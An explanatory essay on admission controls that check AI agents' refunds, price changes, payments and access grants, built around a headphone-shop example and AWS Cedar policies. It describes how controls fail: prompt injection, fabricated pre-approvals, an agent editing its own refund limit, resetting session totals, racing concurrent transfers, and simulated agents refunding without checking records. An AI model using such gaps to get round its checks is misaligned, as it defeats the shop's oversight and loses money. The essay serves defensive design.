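# Authority checks before AI agents change prices, issue refunds, move money or grant access

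## What an authority check asks before an agent acts

Before an AI agent's proposed action runs, an authority check decides whether this actor may take this action now. Online sellers need such checks because they have begun to let agents change prices, create orders, issue refunds, move money and grant access to customer accounts. An agent is an AI model that can take actions through software tools as well as write text. It acts by sending a tool call, a structured request to a program, such as "refund order 4417, $120". The model generates that request the same way it generates a sentence, so a mistaken refund request looks just as well formed as a correct one.

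The admission layer makes the check. It sits outside the agent, between the tool call and the program that would carry it out, and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or hold for approval. Older shop software had less need of this layer. Patel (2026), in *Authorization Before Autonomy*, observes that companies designed most commerce systems for people, scheduled jobs and fixed workflows, and a customer cannot persuade a fixed workflow to issue a refund.

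### One refund, from message to log

Suppose a shop sells headphones for $120. Each pair costs the shop $70. The shop requires a margin of at least 20% of the price and lets its support agent refund up to $100 without approval. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-level scale of autonomy for agents that handle money. The shop's agent is at level 1, where an agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits and people approve the exceptions.

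A customer writes that one earcup has gone silent and asks for a refund. The customer is the requester, and the shop is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. The agent looks up order 4417, finds a payment of $120 and sends the tool call for the refund. Before any money moves, the admission layer reads the order entry itself, because the agent's account of it could be wrong. It finds the payment, a delivery date inside the return window and no earlier refund, but returns a hold because $120 is over the $100 limit. An employee checks the request against the order and approves it. The layer then releases the refund for that order and amount only, and the payment program runs it.

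The log needs separate entries for the decision and the outcome, because the payment program can still fail after the layer allows a request. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts an allowed attempt against the agent's quota even when its outcome is unknown. If the customer had asked for $40 back over a scratched case, and the shop's rules covered scratches, the layer would have allowed the refund at once. If the order entry had already recorded a full refund, the layer would have denied the request.

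AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an admission layer of this kind, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the launch in March of that year. In AWS's tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the reader sets up a refund tool, puts a gateway in front of it and attaches one rule, which permits refunds under $1,000. The engine permits a request for $500 and refuses one for $2,000, because it refuses anything that no rule permits. It also logs its decisions. This single rule covers little, however. The tool's only input is the amount, with no order number, and the tutorial switches off the gateway's login for simplicity, though AWS tells readers to turn it on in production. Anyone who reached the demonstration gateway could request a $999 refund without an order, and the engine would permit it.

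The AWS engine returns only allow or deny. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents at the boundary of the machine they run on, makes a general argument for a third answer, hold, which keeps an action from taking effect until someone decides whether to allow it. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where the agent's information came from and on intentions that nobody could specify in advance, so a monitor limited to two answers must err toward either blocking legitimate actions or letting attacks through. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the agent waits and resumes only after explicit approval, although the system can also be set to approve automatically, which turns the hold back into an allow. *Kairos* also requires the monitor to tell the agent when a held action is refused. Otherwise, a support agent may assure the customer that the money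 is on its way.

### Why a valid login does not settle the matter

The headphone shop's agent connects to the payment system with an API key, a secret string that identifies the program using it. The key is valid all day, and equally valid for a $40 refund, a $120 refund and a $120 refund on somebody else's order, so checking the key does not distinguish between them.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for proving who may act for an organisation, distinguishes two failures that can occur even when credentials are valid. In the first, a legitimate agent acts outside its scope. In the second, a compromised or unregistered program misuses a valid delegation, which is a principal's grant of part of its authority to an agent. Prompt injection can cause the first failure when an agent mistakes text in a message or web page for an instruction and acts on it under its own genuine key.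 Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when a less powerful requester leads it to use its power on the requester's behalf.

Adding credentials does not ensure that an agent acts correctly. *Action Evidence Boundary* (2026), a proposal for systems that carry out requests from elsewhere, lists what such a system might receive: a credential, a delegation, a permit, a human authorization and a policy decision. None of these alone is enough to settle every question the system must resolve before it changes its records. *RAILS* (2026) gives an example in which a user authorizes a shopping agent to replace a laptop charger. The agent carries a mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what the buyer has authorized, which limits it to approved merchants and a ceiling of $60. Every identity, delegation and payment check passes, but the agent buys a 65-watt charger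 when the user needs 100 watts. The mandate limited only merchants and price, so checking the purchase against it could not have caught the mistake.

### The four questions

A shop therefore must settle four things about each proposed action. It makes sense to settle them in order, because the shop can't look up the right limit until it knows who is acting.

An authority check establishes who is acting and for whom. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents that run scientific computing jobs, distinguishes identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorization, which determines which of those actions the agent may take alone. In a shop, the check must also establish which agent is acting. In Patel's example, a support agent takes part in the same workflow as a pricing agent but does not gain pricing authority by doing so.

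*Do the source records support the action?* A source record is the authoritative stored fact, such as an order or payment entry, as opposed to what someone types in a chat. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reproduces a simulated conversation in which a customer claims that the airline cancelled a flight, and the agent makes a prohibited cancellation and refund without looking up the flight's status. In a retail case from *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which callers try to manipulate agents, a caller cites a fabricated pre-approval and asks for a $129.99 return to be paid as a new store credit and mailed to an address of her choosing. The shop permits a new credit only if the account's list of authorised credits has a matching entry. A separate offline process writes that list, so the caller cannot change it, and this account has no entry. The correct resolution is an ordinary refund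 to the gift card already on the account.

*Do the business policy and pricing rules allow it?* Business policy means the seller's rules on refunds, discounts, prices and access. For the headphones, a price *p* must satisfy (*p* − 70) / *p* ≥ 0.20, which gives *p* ≥ 70 / 0.80, or $87.50. People have to turn such rules into code, and they sometimes make mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language its customers use to write rules, describes a shop where only John may process refunds, and only refunds of "$500 or less". The code below that description permits only amounts *less than* 500, so John's refund of exactly $500 would fail. The difference is small, but the engine enforces the code, not the written description. *Agenra* has a more serious form of the same limit. Its monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody installed, and if a directory returns a wrong address,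 the monitor will apply its lookup rule correctly and still use the wrong address.

*Whose approval is needed?* An approval is a second party's decision that a specific held action may run. Under separation of duties, no single party may both propose and approve the same consequential action, so an agent cannot approve one it proposed.

The table applies the questions to the headphone shop.

| Proposed action | Who acts, for whom | What the records must contain | What the rules must allow | Who approves |
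|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | An agent with a pricing grant, for the shop | Current unit cost ($70) | A price of $87.50 or more | A manager, for changes outside the grant |
| Create an order | The shop's agent, or a buyer's agent for the buyer | Stock, listed price, delivery address | The price and any discount | The buyer, unless a mandate covers the purchase |
| Refund or transfer money | Support agent, for the shop, at a customer's request | Payment received, earlier refunds, receiving account | A return inside policy, for no more than the customer paid | An employee, above $100 |
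| Grant account access | Support agent, for the shop; the requester may be a stranger | Proof that ties the requester to the account | That kind of access, for that person | The account holder or an administrator |
| Change a rule | Normally a person, for the shop | The rule now in force | The change itself, under the rules for changing rules | Someone other than the proposer, every time |

The last row needs the most care, because a refund limit doesn't constrain an agent that can edit it. *PegasusAI Studio* lets its agents edit a user's project files without confirmation but always prompts the user before an agent edits its own configuration, since that could change what the agent may do next.

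An authority check can also require too much. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks every action that changes something until facts confirmed by tools meet all the conditions in the policy and the customer has consented, where the policy requires consent. Its instructions also forbid adding conditions that the policy does not contain, so a customer with a good claim and a complete record should get the money.

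### From the reference monitor to admission control

The idea is over fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its advisers worried about a malicious user who was authorized to log in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running it may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

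Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof. The system must invoke it every time, because any program that skips it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise there are no grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements. The operating system of a Honeywell machine of the period had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the third. Anderson's panel also noted what the idea does not cover, above all the positive identification of users, which the panel took for granted.

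A grid cell can record that the support agent may use the refund tool, but it can't easily record a condition such as "up to $100, if the order entry contains a payment". Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, handles such conditions by splitting the decision into steps. According to its documentation, a request passes a login step, then an authorization step that considers the user, the action and the object it affects, and then admission control. Admission controllers can read the contents of the change, and any one of them can stop it, whereas approval from any one module is enough in the authorization step. Admission controllers don't check requests that only read data, so they wouldn't stop an agent from copying out customer addresses. Since version 1.9, administrators can also place admission checks in a separate program outside the server (Kubernetes,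 2018).

If a separate program runs the authority check, it can be down when a request arrives. A system fails closed if it refuses an action when the check cannot be completed, and fails open if it lets the action through. In Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, failing closed is the default, after a wait of ten seconds unless the administrator sets another limit. Failing closed can also prevent repairs. In an outage recounted in *Kubelings*, a training course from iximiuz Labs, an unavailable check blocked the changes that would have repaired the cluster. For the headphone shop, a late refund does less harm than a wrong one, so failing closed is the sensible choice for money. However, a shop should make sure that its staff can switch off a misbehaving agent while the admission layer is down.

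Recent designs for AI agents return to Anderson's requirements, sometimes by name. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines the check as a function, authorize(*T*, *P*, *Π*) → (*D*, *L*). *T* is the tool call, *P* the agent's "passport" of identity and limits, *Π* the policy, *D* the decision (allow, deny or escalate) and *L* a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same decision, without using an AI model, and the check must deny the call if the passport has expired or the policy is missing. This rules out having a second language model review proposed commands, which many agent systems in production do, according to *Tether* (2026). A second model may catch a problem that no rule covers, but nobody can test it completely, and the message that misled the first model may also mislead it.

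The function in *Before the Tool Call* checks one tool call at a time, so it can miss a pattern across calls. For example, two $60 refunds on one order total $120, but each is under a $100 limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore treats checks on the history of calls as a separate family, and adds that they work only when the monitor observes the relevant calls.

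### Whether the check really lies outside the agent

Vendors now describe many things as controls on agents, and a shop needs a way to tell which of them can stop a refund. Felix B. (2026) offers a five-question test in *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*. In these questions, the "executor" is whatever carries out the action, including the agent and its workflow.

1. Can the action run when nobody outside the executor has allowed it?
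2. Can the executor approve, bypass, overwrite or issue its own admission?
3. Does the admission record exist before execution?
4. Do a denial, a timeout, missing evidence and an absent authority all fail closed?
5. Does final authority lie outside the executor's trust domain?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the control is a "surrogate boundary", which only looks like a barrier. If the answer to the fourth is no, the control is fail-open. The draft separately requires each decision to apply to the exact action that runs, so an approval for order 4417 cannot be used for order 4418. Audit logs, dashboards, rollback and human approvals that the executor can bypass do not count as boundaries.

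If the headphone shop writes "never refund more than $100" into its agent's instructions, it fails the first question, because the refund program will still run without anyone's permission. If a separate program enforces the limit but the agent also holds a database password that lets it record refunds directly, the shop fails the second. To pass, the shop must make the refund program accept only what the admission layer releases, and give the agent no way to change the layer's rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) does this by keeping the policy and the keys on a separate host, where an agent under an attacker's influence can neither forge an approval nor rewrite its own rules.

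The test has gaps. The draft never defines "trust domain", so it is hard to say whether an agent and a policy engine that run in the same company's cloud account belong to one domain or two. It also has no bearing on whether the decisions are any good. An outside service that approved everything could pass all five questions. (Kubernetes once offered a controller of that sort, AlwaysAdmit, and deprecated it because it was the same as having no controller.)

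The document is also only an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and it was due to expire on 17 November 2026. The author's contact page shares its name with a product, AI Admissibility, which Product Hunt's *AI Admissibility* listing describes as an external allow-or-deny boundary, so the author probably has a commercial interest in how the questions are answered. The questions are still worth asking a vendor. Official work is at an earlier stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of its cybersecurity centre, still has the status "Soliciting Comments".

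### The kinds of evidence

Design arguments like Anderson's can show that a check in the wrong place must fail, but they don't show how often agents propose bad refunds. Payment specifications set out what a conforming system must verify, but they aren't evidence that any shop does so. Controlled experiments come closest to measuring the effect of a check, because researchers can run the same customer requests with and without one. However, the customers are usually simulated, and the rules are often tidier than a real shop's. Shops that agents run for weeks add suppliers, stock and people who want a discount, but there is usually no matching shop for comparison. Incidents and court decisions prove that a failure happened and sometimes show who had to pay for it. They don't give a failure rate, because they become public only when someone reports or sues.

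## Whether the agent may take the action

An agent's effective authority (*E*) covers only actions that its principal may take (*P*), that the principal has delegated to it (*D*), that its role allows (*R*), and that the requester is entitled to ask for (*Q*). In set notation, *E* = *P* ∩ *D* ∩ *R* ∩ *Q*. An action missing from any one set is unauthorized, even if the other three include it.

In the headphone shop example, Ben bought a $60 speaker, order 4418. Ana logs in to her own account, gives the support agent Ben's order number and asks for a refund. The shop may refund any of its orders, it has delegated refunds of up to $100 to the agent, and the support role includes the refund tool, so *P*, *D* and *R* all contain "refund order 4418, $60". *Q* does not, because the shop lets customers request refunds only on orders they placed. So the admission layer should deny the request. If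 Ben had asked, the layer would have checked the facts and the refund policy next.

The layer has to work out *Q* from the login session, which identifies the requester, and from the order entry, which identifies the buyer. If the agent supplies either fact, Ana can get the refund by typing that she is Ben. Legitimate exceptions also need a record. For example, a shop that accepts returns from gift recipients could store a gift code with the order.

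A shop needs a separate list of what customers may ask for, and it can't derive that list from its staff permissions. Much of the published advice assumes that the requester is an employee. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). This works for staff because they can usually do the tasks they give an agent themselves, but it doesn't work for customers. Ben has no permission to run the refund program, so an agent with only his permissions could never refund him.

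Oracle's prototype Intent Authorization Engine adds a tighter limit by restricting the agent to what the user asked for. In Oracle's example, a user with permission to read and delete files asks for this month's sales report. The engine lets the agent read the report but blocks an attempt to delete it, because the user didn't ask for a deletion. The same limit would stop the shop's agent from refunding Ben when he only wanted to know where his parcel was. Oracle reports no measurements, and its post doesn't specify how the engine turns a request into a fixed scope. If a language model sets the scope, a misleading message could widen it from the start.

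These limits control what the shop's software will run. The legal doctrine of apparent authority governs whether Ben could hold the shop to a refund that the agent promised without authority.

### The confused deputy

The most common mistake is to check only the agent's own permissions. If Ben is allowed to issue a $60 refund and Ana is not, the agent still makes the same tool call for either of them, "refund order 4418, $60". A check based only on the agent and the call will therefore either allow Ana's refund or wrongly refuse Ben's. Lowering the agent's limit to $50 doesn't help, because it would block Ben's refund too.

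*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name. It describes a loss of data at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

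Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The staff kept adding conditions to the rule for opening a file until it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. A new system call that let it choose between them helped until some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

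The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its key to the payment system corresponds to the compiler's home-directory licence, and the order number Ana types corresponds to the file name.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. In the shop, Ben's login would give the agent's session references to Ben's orders, and the refund tool would accept a reference instead of an order number. Ana's session would contain no reference to order 4418, so the agent would have no way to request a refund for it. The essay reports that operating systems built on this principle were smaller and performed well, but Hardy's company, Key Logic, built one, so this is not an independent assessment. Capabilities also do not help once a thief has logged in as Ben, because the session then receives Ben's references.

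AWS recommends something close to this for employees' agents. In an example from Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026), sales and finance staff share one agent. Each request includes the employee's login token, a signed record of who they are and which department they work in. The customer database then returns only that department's records, whatever the agent asks for. AWS acknowledges that its document search is weaker because it filters at the application layer, and recommends separate document stores where a business needs strict isolation.

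### Passing authority on

An agent often receives its authority through a chain of delegations. Suppose the shop's owner lets a manager approve refunds up to $500. The manager lets the support agent issue refunds up to $100 until 31 December, and the support agent starts a helper to deal with scratched cases. The helper's grant should be no wider than the support agent's in any respect. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) includes in this limit the permitted actions, the period of validity, the right to delegate further and how far, the number of helpers, how many may run at once, and any continuing obligations.

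Checking one number is not enough. A $40 grant that runs until February is smaller than a $100 grant that ends in December, but it also ends later, so it is not narrower. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls this kind of change a lateral reconfiguration and treats the two grants as incomparable. A system that accepts only narrower grants should reject the change.

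Several narrow grants can together give an agent too much authority. If the support agent may refund $500 a day and starts five helpers with $500 a day each, no helper exceeds the agent's own limit, but together they can pay out $2,500 a day. Zhu and Wang's system prevents this by counting everything under the same issuer, controller and policy version toward one total, so a new grant number does not start a new total. It can also prevent any one agent from holding certain permissions at the same time, such as permission to read sensitive data and permission to publish outside the company.

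AWS's service can also cap running totals, but AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that these totals cover only one session and that the caller supplies the session number. Anyone who controls that number can restart the totals from zero. A shop that wants the cap to hold must generate the session number itself, outside the agent.

*Provable Authority*, a payments proposal by the company ChainIT, would permanently record each grant of authority to an agent. The record would include who made the grant, its purpose, the permitted payees, the limits per payment and in total, the period it covers, and whether the agent may delegate further. An agent could use only the authority that a person or organisation had granted it. Because the record proves only that somebody made the grant, the system would check whether the grant is still valid each time the agent relies on it. The system would also set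 money aside before authorizing a payment, so two simultaneous requests could not both spend the last $100 of a budget. The proposal includes no evaluation of the design.

To enforce this, a business has to tell agents and sub-agents apart. At its 2026 conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). That identity determines which role applies, but the requester's entitlements still have to come from the requester's login.

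### Expiry, revocation and the refund already in the queue

A grant ends when it reaches its written expiry date or when someone revokes it early. Either way, the effect is clear for a refund that no agent has proposed yet, because the next check finds no valid grant and denies the refund. The effect is also clear for a refund that the payment company has already sent. Revoking the grant doesn't reverse it, so the shop has to ask for the money back.

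The harder case lies between the two. Suppose the layer allows Ben's $60 refund at 11:50 and queues it. At noon the shop discovers a fraud and cuts the agent's limit to $50. At 12:10 a worker program takes the refund off the queue, confirms that the refund has permission and pays it.

Shajari proposes an authority epoch, a counter that goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. Each authorization carries the number that was current when the system issued it. In Shajari's example, the system authorizes an order under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which moves the counter to 42. The program that guards the final step compares the numbers, rejects the order and requires a complete new check. Nobody edited a policy, so a system that watches only for policy edits would have missed the change. In the shop, the new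 check would send Ben's refund to an employee because $60 now exceeds the agent's limit.

A single counter creates repeated work because advancing it invalidates everything in the queue, including a $15 refund that is fine under either limit. Shajari reduces this work by advancing the counter only when authority has changed, and by tracking which evidence supports which permission so that a change triggers a new check only for the permissions it affects. *Provable Authority* accepts a recent stored copy of a grant's status for low-risk payments but requires a live lookup for high-risk ones. That seems reasonable for a shop with many small refunds, as long as it decides in advance how old a stored status may be.

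A gap remains between the last check and the payment. Zhu and Wang close it by requiring the program that carries out the action to use up a single-use permit in the same step. They state that their design isn't satisfied by checking in one program and then calling another that doesn't handle the permit. For a refund through an outside payment company, the company would have to accept and cancel the permit itself. A shop that can't arrange that can only shorten the gap.

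Revoking an agent's grant should also stop its helpers. Zhu and Wang's system disables every grant that descends from a revoked one. This is harder when the helpers run elsewhere. AWS's history-based rules do not carry over when a request moves to another AWS account or region, and any outside component in the chain must pass along the identifying token. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will run agents across many clouds and applications, and that the industry has not fully worked out how to govern them together.

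When someone adds or updates a history-based rule in AWS's service, the service ends the open sessions because their records no longer match the current rules. The next session starts with an empty history, which keeps old records from causing wrong decisions but also resets running totals to zero. An agent that had used up its allowance could therefore spend it again after an unrelated edit, unless the shop keeps its totals elsewhere.

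### Writing the rule for a policy engine

A policy engine is a program that compares requests with written rules. Cedar, the language AWS developed for such rules, describes every request in four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context. Cedar uses "principal" for whoever makes the request, here the support agent, and not for the party it acts for. A shop that ran Cedar itself could write its refund rule like this:

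```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.buyer == context.requester &&
  context.amount <= 100
};
```

The upper part sets the scope, which is this agent taking this action on any order. The lower part sets two conditions. One compares the buyer on the order entry with the logged-in requester, and the other compares the amount with the limit. The admission layer fills in the buyer and the requester from the shop's records.

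| Request | Does the rule apply? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for $60 back on order 4418 | Yes. Ben is the buyer, and 60 is within the limit | Allow |
| Ana asks for $60 back on order 4418 | No. The buyer is Ben | Deny, because no rule permits it |

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, which its documentation calls default deny, so the shop did not have to write a rule against strangers. A rule can also begin with "forbid", and a forbid that applies overrides every permit. AWS's sample code includes an emergency rule that forbids all refunds. While such a rule is in force, Ben's request fails too, wherever the rule appears in the list.

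Cedar also skips any rule that produces an error, which can be dangerous when the rule forbids something. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders with a fraud flag, but old orders have no fraud-flag field. On an old order, the forbid rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the permit rule allows the refund. Skipping a permit rule is safer because it can only make the system stricter. AWS's service reduces the risk by checking each rule against a description of the available tools before the rule takes effect.

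AWS's service cannot run the shop's rule as written. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in every rule is the gateway that tool calls pass through, so a rule can't look up who bought order 4418. It can check the login token and the inputs of the tool call. The token deserves more trust because, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, a model cannot alter a customer tier that comes from the token, but it writes the inputs itself. An example rule in the same post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the tool call, so an agent that supplies a wrong date can pass the check.

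The shop could bring the real buyer into the decision in at least two ways. One uses a small program that AWS lets customers run before the Cedar rules. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how this program can add facts to the request. The shop could have it look up the buyer and overwrite whatever the model entered for the buyer.

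The other way is to check what happened earlier in the session. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, accepts every Cedar rule and adds conditions of this kind. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, one rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. That stops an agent from inventing an account number, but not from looking up the wrong account first. With a similar rule for refunds, if the shop's lookup tool will find any order, the agent can look up order 4418 for Ana and the engine will then allow the refund. The rule becomes useful once the tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

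History-based rules also depend on timing. Another example in the guide limits an approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has *completed* since the approval. If an agent sends two transfers at once, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both can go through. AWS advises callers to wait for each action to finish before sending one that depends on it, but a manipulated agent may not wait. *Provable Authority* proposes setting the money aside first, which would prevent this.

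### Grants and rule changes

Access grants and rule changes need stricter treatment than other actions because they affect the results of later checks. A wrong refund costs the shop the amount refunded. But if the agent replaces the email address on Ben's account with Ana's, Ana can reset the password and log in as Ben. She will then pass every check on Ben's orders, even though the checks are working correctly, because she is logged in as the account holder. Account takeovers, such as those on Instagram, cause harm in this way.

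Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that no general method can determine in advance whether a set of permissions could ever let an agent obtain a right it should not have. They modelled a system as a grid of rights like Anderson's, which a fixed list of commands can change. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. Commands can also create and delete users and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not hold it before.

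The proof uses a grid to simulate a computer. Rights in the cells stand for the symbols in the computer's memory, commands copy its steps, and creating new users adds memory as needed. Another command leaks a chosen right only if the simulated computer stops. A method that could always tell whether the right leaks could therefore always tell whether a program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

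The result rules out a single procedure that works for every system, but a shop can still analyse its own, and suitable restrictions make the question answerable. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that a procedure exists if each command makes only one change to the grid, though it can be very slow. A procedure also exists if no command can create new users or objects, because the number of possible grids is then finite. For example, with four agents, six tools, and one right that each agent either has or lacks for each tool, there are 24 cells and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible grids, which a computer can search in full. If commands can add rights but never remove them, the computer only needs to keep applying commands that add a right until none adds anything new, which takes at most 24 additions. Zhu and Wang cite the undecidability result as the limit on what they can claim, and restrict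 their own system to a fixed, finite list of ways to acquire rights.

For a shop, this is a reason not to let agents invent new roles or new kinds of grants. Kubernetes has a related restriction, under which a user may create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, at the same scope, or an administrator has given them the "escalate" permission. A similar rule covers assigning roles. Under this rule, a support agent could pass on refund rights but not pricing rights, and the same limit would apply to any chain of helpers it started. But the rule does not limit combinations, so a helper with grants from both the support agent and the pricing agent would hold more permissions than either. Cloud providers apply the same idea to machines. Zhu and Wang note that AWS separates permission to start a server from permission to attach a particular role to it.

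An agent should not be able to activate a change to the rules its actions are checked against, however sensible the change appears. If an agent may refund up to $100 and may also edit that limit, it can raise the limit to $10,000, refund $5,000 and set the limit back. Every check passes and the log contains no violation. An attacker who plants an instruction would naturally try to get the limit changed first.

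The agent can still draft a change to the rules. AWS's analysis tool compares the old rules with the new and reports, for each kind of action, whether the new ones permit more. In AWS's example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited editions, and someone edits the rule so that the block applies only to orders above 200 units. The tool labels this edit "More permissive", even though it adds a condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount. A person other than the proposer can then decide whether to accept the change, as separation of duties requires. The tool doesn't assess whether the discount is a good idea. AWS also lets whoever installs a rule skip this analysis, so the agent must not be able to change that setting.

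As an exception, I expect it would be safe in plain Cedar to let an agent add forbid rules, because a new forbid rule can never turn a denial into an approval. A shop could, for example, let a monitoring agent freeze all refunds on its own. A false alarm would annoy customers but wouldn't lose the shop money. Lifting the freeze should require a person because it allows more actions.

Vendors have also begun to automate the writing of rules. Greenlight, another of AWS's 2026 conference announcements, is meant to derive rules from a company's processes, security guidelines and agents' past behaviour, and to enforce them outside the agents' environment, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. Learning from past behaviour is risky because an agent's repeated mistakes, such as refunding the wrong people, could become rules unless somebody reviews the drafts.

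### Rights that arrive with a purchase

An agent can also gain authority that no one explicitly granted. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a computing service with read-only access. The price, seller and receipt are all correct, but the service comes with an administrator's credential. Checking only the transaction cannot catch this, because the record would look the same if the service had come with a read-only credential. Free services pose the same problem because they don't count against a spending limit.

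They propose separating buying a thing from being able to use it. Whatever the provider returns goes into a store that the agent can't open. A separate program asks the provider what the new credential can do, and a second authority check compares that with what the task allows. The agent gets an indirect reference to the credential only after this check, and the system checks again at each use. The design also treats money and access separately when a purchase goes wrong. A refund returns the money, but the credential keeps working until someone confirms its destruction. Similarly, when an agent for a shop that sells software subscriptions refunds a customer, it has to end the subscription as a separate action, or the customer keeps both the money and the subscription.

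The two autumn prototypes tested these ideas on a small scale. Zhu and Wang, of the firm Accentrust, published theirs in September 2026. They wrote 60 test cases covering five kinds of resource, and their system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which each used only part of the information, such as the price or the login scope, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang had designed the cases to produce this result, so it illustrates their argument but doesn't measure how real payment systems perform. In a further test with real software containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started a container without authorization. The full set of checks took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding network and storage delays. The tests involved no real purchases, and no language model chose any of the actions.

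Shajari's prototype followed in November and used a trading agent with a simulated broker. Shajari tested whether the system denied actions by default, reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. Shajari presents the results as evidence about one implementation in one domain. Both prototypes show that such a system is feasible and follows its rules in cases its developers anticipated. It is still unknown how often real agents act on outdated authority or how much money the extra checks would save.

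Using such a system would also require information from outside the shop. Zhu and Wang searched 32 excerpts from public sources, most of them specifications for payments, commerce and communication between agents, for the 39 facts their second check needs. No excerpt supplied all of them. For now, a business that wants to know what a newly bought credential can do will have to ask the provider.

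## Whether the facts support the action

An agent with full authority to issue refunds can still refund an order that nobody paid for. So after the admission layer establishes who is acting, it also has to check the facts, and for that it needs the source of each one.

Suppose the buyer of the $120 headphones complains that one earcup is silent and attaches a screenshot of a chat in which an employee promises a full refund. The support agent summarizes this as "defective on arrival, refund already agreed". The shop's order entry is a source record, because only the shop's programs can write to it. The complaint is a claim, and the screenshot is a document that the customer supplied and may have edited. The agent's summary adds no evidence to either, and anyone who reads only the summary won't know that both came from the customer.

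Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who handle refunds for merchants and shopping platforms for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*. One described fraudsters who forge outside chat records to show that a merchant had agreed to a refund. A shop that keeps its own chat log can check it for the promise shown in a customer's screenshot. If the promise isn't there, the screenshot is still an unverified claim.

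Whether a database entry counts as a source record depends on who was able to write it. If the customer picked "defective" from a menu on the returns page, the returns table will contain that word, but the entry proves only that the customer picked it.

*refund-guard*, an open-source package that sits between an agent and a payment company, applies this strictly. The agent may supply only an amount and a reason. The shop's server supplies the product, the payment reference, the amount paid, earlier refunds and the purchase date. The documentation calls an order number from the agent "a lookup hint, not proof", since a customer could type someone else's. The package can check that the reason is on the shop's accepted list, but not whether it is true.

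### The facts behind a refund

| Fact | System that should supply it | What cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The order: buyer, item and price | Order system | An order number typed into the chat |
| The payment: amount received, and how | Payment company's record, matched to the order | A screenshot of a bank statement |
| Delivery: whether and when | Carrier's tracking record | The customer's word |
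| Return: whether the item is back | Warehouse's receiving scan | A return label, or the carrier's pickup scan |
| Earlier refunds, credits and reversed charges | Shop's refund ledger and the payment company | The agent's memory of the conversation |

Not every refund needs every row. If the customer cancels before dispatch, there is no delivery to check.

Refund checks should consider where the return status comes from. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues about buyers who received their refund early, shipped the item back and then had the carrier reroute the parcel to themselves. A shop can avoid this loss by waiting for the warehouse scan before it issues the refund, but the scan only proves that a parcel arrived. Other buyers send back counterfeits, so someone has to open the parcel and inspect the item when the goods are expensive.

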